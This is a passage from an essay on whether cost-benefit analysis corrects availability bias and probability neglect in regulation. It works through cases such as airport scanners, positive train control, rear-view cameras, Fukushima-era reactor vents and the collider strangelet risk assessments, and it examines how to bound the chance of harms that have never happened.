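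Politicians may be especially hard to help. Chen and Libgober mention work by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan, who found that asking politicians for justifications made their reasoning more biased. This may be because experienced politicians are better at finding reasons to dismiss inconvenient data.

Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish between judging people by how they reached a conclusion and judging them by whether it turned out to be right. Cost-benefit review mostly judges how the conclusion was reached, so it risks becoming a ritual in which agencies learn to produce documents that look rigorous. Judging people by results has problems too. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases.

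It also takes a long time to learn who was right about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1% and another at 0.1%. After ten years without an accident, both can think they were right, because the first estimate implied a 90% chance of that outcome and the second a 99% chance.

### Are regulators and analysts biased too?

In *Designing a Choice Architecture for Regulators* (2020), Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and Zhoudan Xie asked how regulators' working conditions affect their biases. A commentary on their research from the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that expertise and better data may protect regulators from the availability heuristic. But regulators want support from politicians and the public, so they may follow popular fears even when they know better. In that case, more analysis won't help much unless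 it changes what officials gain by ignoring it.

Agencies may also be biased before the analysis begins. Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, points out that an agency's leaders usually first hear of an issue when staff or politicians ask them to act. If people tend to hold on to their first impression, this will bias agencies towards intervening. Cooper also thinks regulators learn less from their mistakes than companies do, because the effects of a rule take years to appear and those responsible have often left by then.

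Cooper wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets, and based these predictions on laboratory research, not measurements of agencies. The predictions are also rather one-sided, because Cooper expects the availability heuristic to cause overreaction but not neglect. Still, one of Cooper's suggestions would help against both errors. Agencies could have a separate team argue against each proposal, or let economists make their own recommendation, as the Federal Trade Commission does. Cooper warns that this works less well if the economists report to the lawyers in charge of the rule.

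Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested more than half of the analysts who prepare one European country's national risk assessment. They measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In every test, the analysts gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions, compared with at least 45% for master's students in related subjects.

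A 40-minute training session, which included an exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, reduced the bias in both groups. But there was no untrained group to show how much of the improvement came from practice. Heerma van Voss and colleagues mention availability bias as another danger for analysts, but they didn't test for it.

The analysts also tended to think they were less biased than the average person. People who think this have little reason to seek help with their judgment, which is an argument for making the procedure compulsory.

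### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would have to make some dangers vivid without changing the facts, and then let people find the facts for themselves. Suppose several hundred officials and analysts from safety agencies each judge eight hazards. For each hazard they receive a file with 50 years of accident or health records and an estimate of what share of the deaths a rule would prevent. The experimenters would vary three things at random:

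1. *Vividness.* Some files contain a news story about the latest incident, with photographs and interviews with survivors. Others contain a dry report of the same incident.
2. *Probability.* The records show either a low death rate or one ten times as high.
3. *Procedure.* Some participants decide straight away and others first write down their reasons. A third group must look up the death rate and work out how many lives the rule would save. A fourth group does this too, but also puts a money value on the lives.

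All participants then estimate how many people the hazard kills each year and state the most that the country should spend on the rule.

People's estimates of the death rate would show availability bias if those who read a news story gave higher estimates than those who read a dry report of the same records. The first group's memory of the story would have misled them, and looking up the rate should remove the difference.

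Probability neglect would appear in the spending. A simple measure is

sensitivity = log₁₀(spending at the higher rate ÷ spending at the lower rate)

Sensitivity is 1 if people spend ten times as much on a danger that is ten times as likely, and 0 if the probability makes no difference. Suppose that without any procedure, a tenfold increase in probability raises average spending from $10 million to $50 million for dull files and from $40 million to $60 million for vivid ones. The sensitivities are then 0.7 and 0.18. Sunstein would predict such a gap and would expect cost-benefit analysis to bring both figures closer to 1.

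Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether putting a price on life adds anything. Chen and Libgober suspect most of the improvement may come from identifying and counting a policy's effects, while most of the expense and controversy comes from the later steps. If they are right, governments could get much of the benefit without arguing about what a life is worth.

Researchers could also tell some participants that their reviewer strongly supports the rule, and tell others nothing about the reviewer's views. If the first group reports higher death rates from the same records, political pressure has affected the estimates themselves.

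Recruiting enough officials would be hard. Chen and Libgober think it unrealistic to get thousands of policymakers to prepare sophisticated analyses. But Toma and Bell found clear effects with only 191 officials because each judged several programmes. A larger sample of the public could help detect smaller effects.

The most damaging result for the cognitive argument would be that officials wrote down the correct death rate and still wanted to spend as much to save two people a year as to save twenty.

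## What happened when a frightening event met a cost-benefit review?

Nobody has run such an experiment on officials, so the nearest evidence comes from rules that followed a shocking event. In most of the cases below, official analysts calculated that the measure would cost more than it was worth. Measures that Congress had already ordered went ahead anyway, though sometimes later and in a cheaper form, but a bad enough result could stop a measure when the agency was free to choose.

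These cases are not a random sample. The first few are well known because people fought over them, and defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite lead and ozone. Few people hear about it when an agency drops a proposal after seeing the figures, so the list may understate how often analysis prevents an overreaction.

| Measure | Event or harm behind it | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit | Outcome |
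|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport body scanners | Attacks of 2001, failed bombing in 2009 | $1.2 billion a year | Break-even analysis only | Installed before the official analysis |
| Automatic train control | Chatsworth crash, 2008 | $13.2 billion over 20 years | $0.67 billion over 20 years | Congress required it |
| Rear-view cameras | Children killed by reversing cars | $546–620 million a year | $265–396 million a year | Congress required them, but the rule came three years late |
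| Stronger reactor vents | Fukushima, 2011 | $2.0 million per reactor | $0.8 million per reactor | Ordered |
| Filters on those vents | Fukushima, 2011 | $16.1 million per reactor | $1.3 million per reactor | Rejected |
| Less lead in petrol | Slow poisoning | $0.6 billion in 1986 | $7.8 billion in 1986 | Adopted |
| Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | Skin cancer decades later | $21 billion | $3.6 trillion | Adopted |

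### Airport security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security issued many security rules. Its analysts could estimate what a rule would cost, but not how likely an attack was or how much the rule would reduce the risk, so they often used break-even analysis to calculate how many attacks a rule would have to prevent for its benefits to equal its cost.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart think officials seldom went on to ask whether that number was believable. Their 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money* examined the roughly $75 billion a year that Americans had added to domestic security spending since the September 11 attacks. To break even, that spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to go off.

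The break-even figure depends heavily on the kind of attack. If a repeat of 11 September would cost $200 billion, the same spending would break even by preventing one every two or three years. That rate still seems high, but it is much harder to dismiss than four car bombs a day. A break-even figure is therefore of little use unless the analyst justifies the choice of attack.

Body scanners show how the calculation works for a single measure. The government sped up their installation after a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 with a bomb hidden in his underwear. In a separate article, Mueller and Stewart put the cost at $1.2 billion a year, the loss from a successful bombing at $2 billion to $50 billion, and the share of the risk that scanners would remove at 5% to 10%. The break-even point is

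attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

The midpoint of each range gives 1.2 ÷ (26 × 0.075), or about 0.6 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart likewise found that terrorists would have to attempt such an attack from US airports more than once every two years. The share of risk removed is the least reliable of these numbers. If scanners removed half the risk, one attempt every eleven years would be enough.

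The official analysis came too late to affect the main decision. The Transportation Security Administration had already put scanners in many airports when a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it should have asked for public comments first. The agency published the final rule, with a break-even analysis, in 2016.

Mueller and Stewart accept some of the security measures that followed the 2001 attacks. In earlier work they estimated that, per life saved, stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 and air marshals cost $180 million. Both measures were responses to the same fear, but the doors saved over 200 times as many lives per dollar.

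### Automatic train control

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Positive train control systems can automatically stop a train if the driver misses a signal. Before the crash, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had told Congress that the systems' safety benefits would not cover their cost, and it had left them voluntary.

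Thirty-four days after the crash, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring the systems on many main lines. FRA (2010) later called the law a policy decision that safety warranted the systems "despite the implementation costs".

The FRA estimated that those costs would total $13.2 billion over 20 years, against $674 million in benefits, with future sums discounted at 3% a year. These estimates appear in *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. At a 7% rate, the figures are $9.5 billion and $440 million, so costs are about 20 times the benefits at either rate.

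At $10 million per statistical life, the deaths at Chatsworth amount to a loss of $250 million. If we count only deaths and ignore discounting, the systems would have to prevent 53 such crashes in 20 years to cover their cost. The benefits the FRA estimated equal the value of preventing fewer than three.

None of this affected whether the railways had to install the systems, because Congress had ordered it and neither the FRA nor OMB, which reviewed the rule, could cancel that order. The FRA determined that its rule would not cost anyone $100 million or more in any one year, the threshold in a separate law on regulatory burdens, noting that nearly all the costs came directly from the statute.

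The agency could still make the rule cheaper. It amended the details in 2012, and GAO lists the amendment's benefits as savings on equipment for locomotives and tracks. Congress pushed back the original 2015 deadline when railways fell behind, and the systems were not fully in place until the end of 2020.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the law was a plain case of probability neglect. Members of Congress may have known that such crashes were rare and still thought that a railway should not let one driver's mistake kill 25 passengers. That would be the kind of value Biden defended against Breyer. But the law cost about $200 million for each $10 million of benefit, and Congress passed it in five weeks, which is not good evidence that members had considered the cost.

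### Rear-view cameras

In 2002 a father reversed over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, in the family's driveway. Congress named a law after the boy, which required a rule to help drivers see behind their cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) is the rule that resulted. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.)

Reversing cars and other light vehicles killed about 210 people a year and injured 15,000, and 31% of those killed were under five. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent roughly three in ten of these accidents, which would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. But it expected carmakers to fit cameras in 73% of new vehicles by 2018 even without the rule. Equipping the remaining 27% would save only 13 to 15 lives a year and prevent about 1,100 to 1,300 injuries. The cost would be $546–620 million a year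 and the benefits $265–396 million.

NHTSA admitted that carmakers might have been fitting cameras partly because they knew a rule was coming. If so, more of the lives saved and more of the costs are due to the law. In the agency's alternative estimate, costs rise to $827–924 million and benefits to $398–595 million, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

After allowing for injuries and damage to cars, the rule cost $15.9–26.3 million per life saved. Someone who values a statistical life at $10 million could therefore support it only by valuing these lives at about 1.6 to 2.6 times that amount. NHTSA argued that people place a high value on children's lives and that families suffer exceptionally when a parent is the driver. These are reasonable grounds for a higher value, and the multiple is far smaller than the one needed to justify train control. It seems wrong to treat the rule as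 a product of panic just because its monetized costs exceeded its monetized benefits.

The analysis did influence the design. NHTSA tested mirrors and warning sensors, which are cheaper, but drivers often ignored the warnings or paused and kept reversing. The agency therefore kept the requirement for an image of the area behind the car. To reduce costs, it gave manufacturers the full four years the law allowed to comply, dropped a requirement on screen brightness and let them test the durability of parts instead of whole vehicles.

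Cost-benefit review also delayed the rule. Congress wanted it by February 2011, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. The draft went to OIRA in November 2011, when Sunstein still ran the office, and stayed there for about a year and a half, though the normal limit is 90 days. In June 2013 NHTSA set itself a new deadline of January 2015, saying it needed more data on costs and benefits. Safety groups sued in September 2013, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports, and the rule came out in spring 2014.

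Meanwhile the estimated cost fell. *Regulation Review*, commentary from the think tank American Action Forum, attributes this mainly to carmakers adopting cameras while the government was still deciding.

By NHTSA's figures, the rule would prevent 13 to 15 deaths over the lifetimes of each year's new vehicles. The three-year delay therefore meant at least roughly 40 extra deaths, but it also saved at least $1.6 billion. On the agency's own valuation, the money saved was worth more than preventing the deaths and injuries.

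### Vents and filters at nuclear plants

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containment structures, which are meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. If pressure inside rises too high, operators can open a vent before the structure fails. But once the core has melted, the vent also releases radioactive material, most of which a filter would catch.

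The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to install reliable vents in March 2012. It classed the vents as necessary for "adequate protection", a legal category in which it may not consider costs. The staff then analysed the costs and benefits of going further.

The NRC's *Evaluation of Options* considered vents that would keep working after a core melted, at about $2 million per reactor, and vents with filters, at about $15 million plus maintenance. The staff estimated a 1 in 50,000 chance per reactor per year of an accident in which the vents would help. They then worked out what each option would save in radiation doses, damaged property and lost electricity.

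The largest radiation benefit came from protecting the public. Averaged over all the years without an accident, a filter would reduce the total dose to people within 50 miles by 8.2 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.) The staff valued each rem at $2,000 and assumed that the reactors would run for another 25 years, with benefits discounted at 3% a year:

8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $290,000

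The last part of the formula, about 17.6, converts 25 yearly payments into one sum today. Adding savings for plant workers, homes, businesses and the plant itself raised the benefit to $1.3 million per reactor, compared with a cost of $16.1 million.

The staff then assumed that accidents were ten times as likely as the best estimate, and the filters' costs still exceeded their benefits by $2.7 million per reactor. Benefits exceeded costs, by about $350,000, only when the staff also doubled the value of avoiding radiation. With the original values, the filters would break even only if accidents were 12 times as likely as the best estimate, or about 1 in 4,150 per reactor per year. With 31 reactors, that means one accident every 134 years.

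In this case, the historical record suggests a much higher risk than the engineers' model. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and five had suffered major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, which is above the break-even rate. The comparison is crude because it mixes different designs, counts three failures from one tsunami separately, includes Three Mile Island, where the containment held, and ignores the equipment American plants had added since. An official therefore could not settle the matter just by looking up how often accidents happen.

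The cost of an accident was uncertain too. In one of the scenarios behind the staff's estimates, property damage outside the plant came to $850 million. In a more pessimistic simulation, total economic costs were $33 billion, which would raise the benefit of a filter from avoiding such costs from $600,000 to $11.6 million per reactor. However, some people in the industry thought a filter would cost $30–45 million.

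The staff recommended filters anyway. They cited these uncertainties, the practice of most other countries with such reactors, and the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers against a release. They thought benefits they could not put in dollars would make up the difference. A sceptic would reply that an agency can justify almost anything this way after a disaster, since the staff never explained how much those benefits would have to be worth.

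The commissioners did not accept the recommendation. In March 2013, the NRC announced that they had ordered the stronger vents and asked for more study of filters. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*, the nuclear industry had opposed compulsory filters and said there were more effective ways to avoid a release.

Two years later the staff changed their minds. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff, explains that a more detailed model gave a lower estimate of the accident rate and showed that adding water from outside could stop molten fuel from breaching the containment. A filter doesn't stop radiation that escapes by another route, so preventing a breach was often more useful. Even without filters, the estimated risk of fatal cancer was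 less than a tenth of the limit in the NRC's safety goals, though the model left out sabotage and terrorism.

The staff still wanted a formal rule on vents and water, but in August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to drop the rulemaking. Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) objects that the decision shut out public comment and independent experts. The order for stronger vents remained in force.

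The filter decision is the best example here of analysis preventing an expensive response to a frightening event, but the event may not have been a poor guide. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, which concerns a different safety measure, physicist Edwin Lyman calls the NRC's cost-benefit process "defective" because it omits the true costs of an accident like Fukushima. The $33 billion simulation lends his complaint some support.

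### Lead and the ozone layer

If the cognitive argument is right, analysis should also prompt action on dangers that frighten people too little. Lead in petrol is the best-known example. It harmed children's development gradually, and no single event made it front-page news. Early in the Reagan administration, officials considered relaxing the existing limits. EPA's economists then weighed the cost of refining petrol with less lead against the benefits, and in 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90%.

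EPA estimated that in 1986 the rule would cost refiners $608 million and bring $7.8 billion in benefits. Most of the benefits came from new research linking lead to high blood pressure in adults, which EPA did not rely on for its decision. Without that research, the benefits were still $1.9 billion, three times the cost, and included savings on children's medical care and car maintenance.

The chemicals that damage the ozone layer are a less clear-cut example. They were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and the damage would cause more skin cancer over many decades. EPA estimated that the 1987 international agreement to limit them would cost the United States $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165. Nobody can forecast that far ahead accurately, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if EPA had overstated the benefits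 a hundredfold. Sunstein credits analysis of this kind with helping to persuade the Reagan administration to support strong limits.

Fear may have helped in the ozone case as well. Americans had begun to avoid aerosol sprays in the 1970s after news reports about the ozone layer, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Lead is therefore stronger evidence that analysis can make up for a lack of public alarm, though that analysis happened because people inside EPA chose to do it.

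### How much did the analysis change?

When a statute dictated the result, analysts could affect only what Congress had left open, which was the timetable and technical tests for cameras and some of the equipment for trains. NHTSA could not exempt any type of vehicle that the camera law covered. An unfavorable analysis could embarrass Congress but could not override the statute. The train case also gives little hope for the congressional committee that Kuran and Sunstein proposed, because the FRA had already told Congress that the benefits were low relative to the costs, and the crash influenced Congress more than that warning did.

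The NRC had a freer choice and did not apply a strict cost-benefit test. It ordered the stronger vents, which cost 2.6 times their estimated benefits, and refused the filters, which cost 12 times theirs. This is roughly what one would hope for from officials who treat the figures as a guide and allow for what they leave out. But the industry also preferred the cheaper option, so we can't be sure that the analysis made the difference. The NRC was not yet subject to OIRA's review and was more independent of the president than most agencies. That makes it the closest of these bodies to Breyer's group of insulated experts, though its critics would say it was not well insulated from the industry.

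Review delayed or redesigned more of these measures than it stopped. Part of its effect may come from making officials wait. The train law took 34 days, while the NRC made its final decision on filters more than four years after Fukushima, when there was less public pressure and the staff had a better model. Waiting helps if the first reaction was exaggerated but does harm if the danger is real. By EPA's estimates, a year's delay to the lead rule would have cost the country about $7 billion.

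## What is left of the correction when the harm has never happened?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff could at least compare their model with five meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years. For some dangers the count is zero. No physics experiment has set off a runaway reaction, and no AI system has killed a million people. Whether cost-benefit analysis can still correct people's judgment of such dangers depends on which part of the procedure one means, because it does four separate jobs:

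- *Listing.* Officials write down every effect they can find, including those that nobody had in mind.
- *Counting.* They replace what they happen to remember with how often the harm has occurred.
- *Multiplying.* They weigh the harm by its probability.
- *Explaining.* They put their reasons in writing for a reviewer, which also makes them wait.

Counting past harms does the most to correct availability bias, but it is impossible when the harm has never happened. Analysts can still multiply the size of the harm by its probability, but someone has to supply that probability. Listing and explaining need no record of past harm, though they have other problems.

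### What fifty quiet years can prove

If a harm has a chance p of happening in any year, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, fifty quiet years would be a remarkable piece of luck, with a chance of only 0.5%, so we can reject 10% with some confidence. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would give such a quiet record a 5% chance. For a long record, this upper bound is very nearly

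highest yearly chance = 3 ÷ n

because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Fifty quiet years therefore rule out yearly chances above about 6%. They do not rule out 5%, or 1%, and an official who finds no cases in the files and writes down zero is guessing.

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and guards against a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, the equivalent of a million deaths at $10 million each. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 50,000 ($200 million ÷ $10 trillion). The table assumes that the rule would remove the danger completely.

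| Yearly chance of the disaster | Yearly benefit of the rule | Benefit ÷ cost | Chance of 50 quiet years without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | 10 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 50,000 | $200 million | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 500,000 | $20 million | 0.1 | 99.99% |

Nobody can tell from the record whether the rule is an excellent bargain or a waste of money. If someone starts out thinking the top and bottom rows are equally likely, fifty years without the harm should lower the chance they give the top row only from 50% to 49.75%. Ruling out even a 1 in 50,000 annual chance of the harm would take about 150,000 years without it.

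Old records were far more useful in the earlier example of the explosion and the lung disease. The explosion rule would pay for itself only if there were an explosion every two and a half years, and fifty years of records can easily refute that. The larger the possible loss, the lower the break-even probability, and the less a record with no incidents helps to rule it out.

A harm that nobody has witnessed may still have left physical evidence. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book in which the judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world. Asteroids ten kilometres wide hit the Earth once every 50 to 100 million years, Parson writes, while ten-metre ones arrive more than once a year. Astronomers can track asteroids and study old impacts on the Earth and Moon. Their estimates imply an average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all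 from impacts too rare for anyone to remember.

Cost-benefit analysis can still correct neglect of a harm that has never happened. Posner considered a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people and had about a 1 in 250,000 chance of hitting Earth each year. He valued the loss at $3 quadrillion, which makes the expected loss $12 billion a year, while the world was spending about $4 million a year on the problem. Parson agrees that governments should do more, but adds that the comparison doesn't show how much more. That depends on what telescopes and deflection attempts would achieve, and if nothing could reduce the risk, the right amount to spend would be zero.

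### Out of mind until someone tells the story

People who learn about risks from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, and no one has experience of an unprecedented harm. Sunstein argued in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2005) that people resist paying to prevent harms decades away because such harms do not come to mind. Yudkowsky applied the point to human extinction, which nobody has seen, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He cites research on flood plains suggesting that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. A dam that stops small floods can then make matters worse, because people build more on the land it protects.

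The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the political side of this the "tragedy of the uncommons" (Wiener 2016). In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared pasture or fishery because each of them gains by taking a little more. Societies often learn from early losses how to prevent this, but with rare catastrophes there may be no early loss to learn from. Wiener thinks this inability to learn is a better reason for acting in advance than uncertainty as such.

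Wiener also reverses Breyer's picture of experts and the public. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers but less about rare catastrophes, so a group of insulated experts would mostly add concern about the catastrophes. One reason to be cautious about the experts' worry is that people who already fear a catastrophe may be the most likely to become experts on it.

Numbers alone do not always overcome probability neglect. Posner (2008) mentions in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that before the 2005 flood in New Orleans, the Army's engineers had put the chance of such an event at 0.33% a year. Over thirty years that comes to almost 10%. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein suggested a different remedy in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which was to remind people of cases in which things did go wrong. An unprecedented harm has no such cases, so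 people can only be told a story about what might happen, and they can remember plenty of false alarms about the end of the world.

A good story can produce the opposite error. Yudkowsky describes a study in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. In another study, business students about to fly to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights, and $7.44 to cover the whole trip.

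Sunstein describes a related experiment about an invented disease said to be spreading on campus. Students who read about easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, rated their chance of catching it higher than did students who read about an inflamed liver. Analysts can check a story about a catastrophe even when there is no record of one. If the story needs five things to happen, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 3% chance, however convincing it sounds. But if disaster could come by any of seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a story happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes leads to disaster. He warns that detailed reassurances mislead people in the same way as detailed scares, since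 "we are safe because of A, B, C, D and E" may fail if any one of the five is false.

### When a blank counts as zero

Listing a benefit does little good if it doesn't affect the total. Suppose the agency behind the $200 million rule declines to guess a probability. The summary then has a figure for the cost but describes the benefit only in words. A reader who adds up the figures gets a net loss of $200 million, the same result as if the disaster were impossible.

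This can happen even when the evidence is good, as with EPA's 2026 rule on gas turbines. The rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*, but EPA gave the health benefits no dollar value. An EPA spokesperson told The Republic that leaving out the dollar value does not mean ignoring people's health, and officials can indeed weigh something they have not priced. But Holmstead, a former EPA official, told WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that a sophisticated analysis has to try to put money values on both sides. And if the uncertainty EPA cited justifies leaving out a dollar value for fine particles, which scientists have studied for decades, it also justifies leaving one out for every harm that has never happened.

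*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public regulatory analysis that had tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster caused by hostile AI. Some of the climate models behind the government's price on carbon left out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues more generally that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss whatever is improbable or hard to quantify. If he is right, cost-benefit analysis can reinforce the neglect it is meant to correct.

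Break-even analysis prevents the worst of this problem. The agency can write that its rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 50,000, and explain why it thinks a reduction of that size is plausible. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to give numbers wherever possible, along with a written case that makes sense without them.

It is also hard to know where a list of possible catastrophes should end. In a 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener pointed out that the number of dangers one can imagine grows without limit as one considers less likely ones. The list should also include the remote dangers of taking precautions, not only those of doing nothing. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

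### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

The best-documented attempt to multiply probability by harm, and explain the result, for a harm that has never happened concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began running in 2000. It smashes atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some physicists had speculated that a collision might create a "strangelet", a speck of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nearby nuclei, convert them into more of itself and keep growing until the Earth was a dense ball roughly a hundred metres across.

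Most physicists thought this almost impossible. When one of them, Frank Wilczek, said publicly that such a disaster was "not plausible", journalists began calling, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Here the public was more worried than the experts, the reverse of Wiener's pattern. But the scare led to a proper review. Brookhaven appointed a panel, and a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, did its own study.

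Both groups had theoretical reasons to think strangelets harmless or impossible. They also had a very long record to draw on, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. As with the fifty quiet years, this record gives an upper limit on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that the Brookhaven panel's limits for ten years of running ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion. They varied because nobody knew how a strangelet would behave. The CERN group's main limit, which relied on how often stars explode, was 2 in 100 million.

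Posner put such figures into a cost-benefit analysis. He valued the end of the world at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion living people and another 6 billion future ones at $50,000 each. With a chance of 1 in 10 million a year,

$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year,

or about $500 million over ten years, with later years discounted at 3%. Without the risk, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million. With it, they fell short by $100 million.

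Parson shows that it takes little to change the answer. The last row of this table applies Posner's method to the Brookhaven panel's highest limit.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe a year | Where it comes from | Cost of the risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven's lowest limit | $10,000 |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN's main limit | $10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's choice | $500 million |
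| 1 in 1 million | Brookhaven's highest limit | $5 billion |

The other figures were no firmer. Posner called his estimate of the collider's benefits, $250 million a year, a "wild guess". He valued each life at $50,000 because he thought people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very unlikely death, although he recognised that this indifference might be a mistake. He wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even at a low value. Valuing the 6 billion people then alive at the $10 million per life used elsewhere in these examples would raise every figure in the last column a hundredfold. Parson thinks the exercise is a "salutary discipline" because it makes people ask what the research is worth and who bears the risk. He doubts that it could ever decide the matter, and expects people to pick numbers that support a choice they have already made.

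### Is an upper limit an estimate?

Kent identifies a deeper problem with Posner's estimate. The physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk. Multiplying a limit by the loss gives the highest possible expected loss, and the true figure may be zero. Kent writes that the risk is exactly zero if current physics is right.

Kent therefore asks instead whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit. CERN's limit of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by 6 billion people, gives 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's highest limit gives 60,000. Kent is sure that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so neither limit could show by itself that the machine was safe enough.

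The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd", but the analysis is meant to show that billions of people would share the risk. These experts overlooked that despite their knowledge of physics. Their mistake is understandable, since most people would happily accept a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, which is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack.

Brookhaven's panel made a worse mistake. Its first draft said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that the panel had confused ruling out near-certain destruction with ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced at least ten thousand dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules that out completely. But if the risk were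 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have produced only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving anyway. The expected number has to be three to reach the usual 95% confidence, which makes all the panel's limits three times weaker.

One objection is that Kent weighs the risk without the benefits. He replies that his comparison already includes them, because people would refuse to trade 120 certain deaths for the collider despite what physicists might learn from it. His reply is persuasive if we consider only the limits. It doesn't show that running the collider was a mistake, because the theoretical arguments were strong and Kent deliberately left them aside.

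### What if the safety argument is wrong?

The theoretical arguments might contain mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. A reader has to allow for the other possibility:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

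Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives are at stake. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

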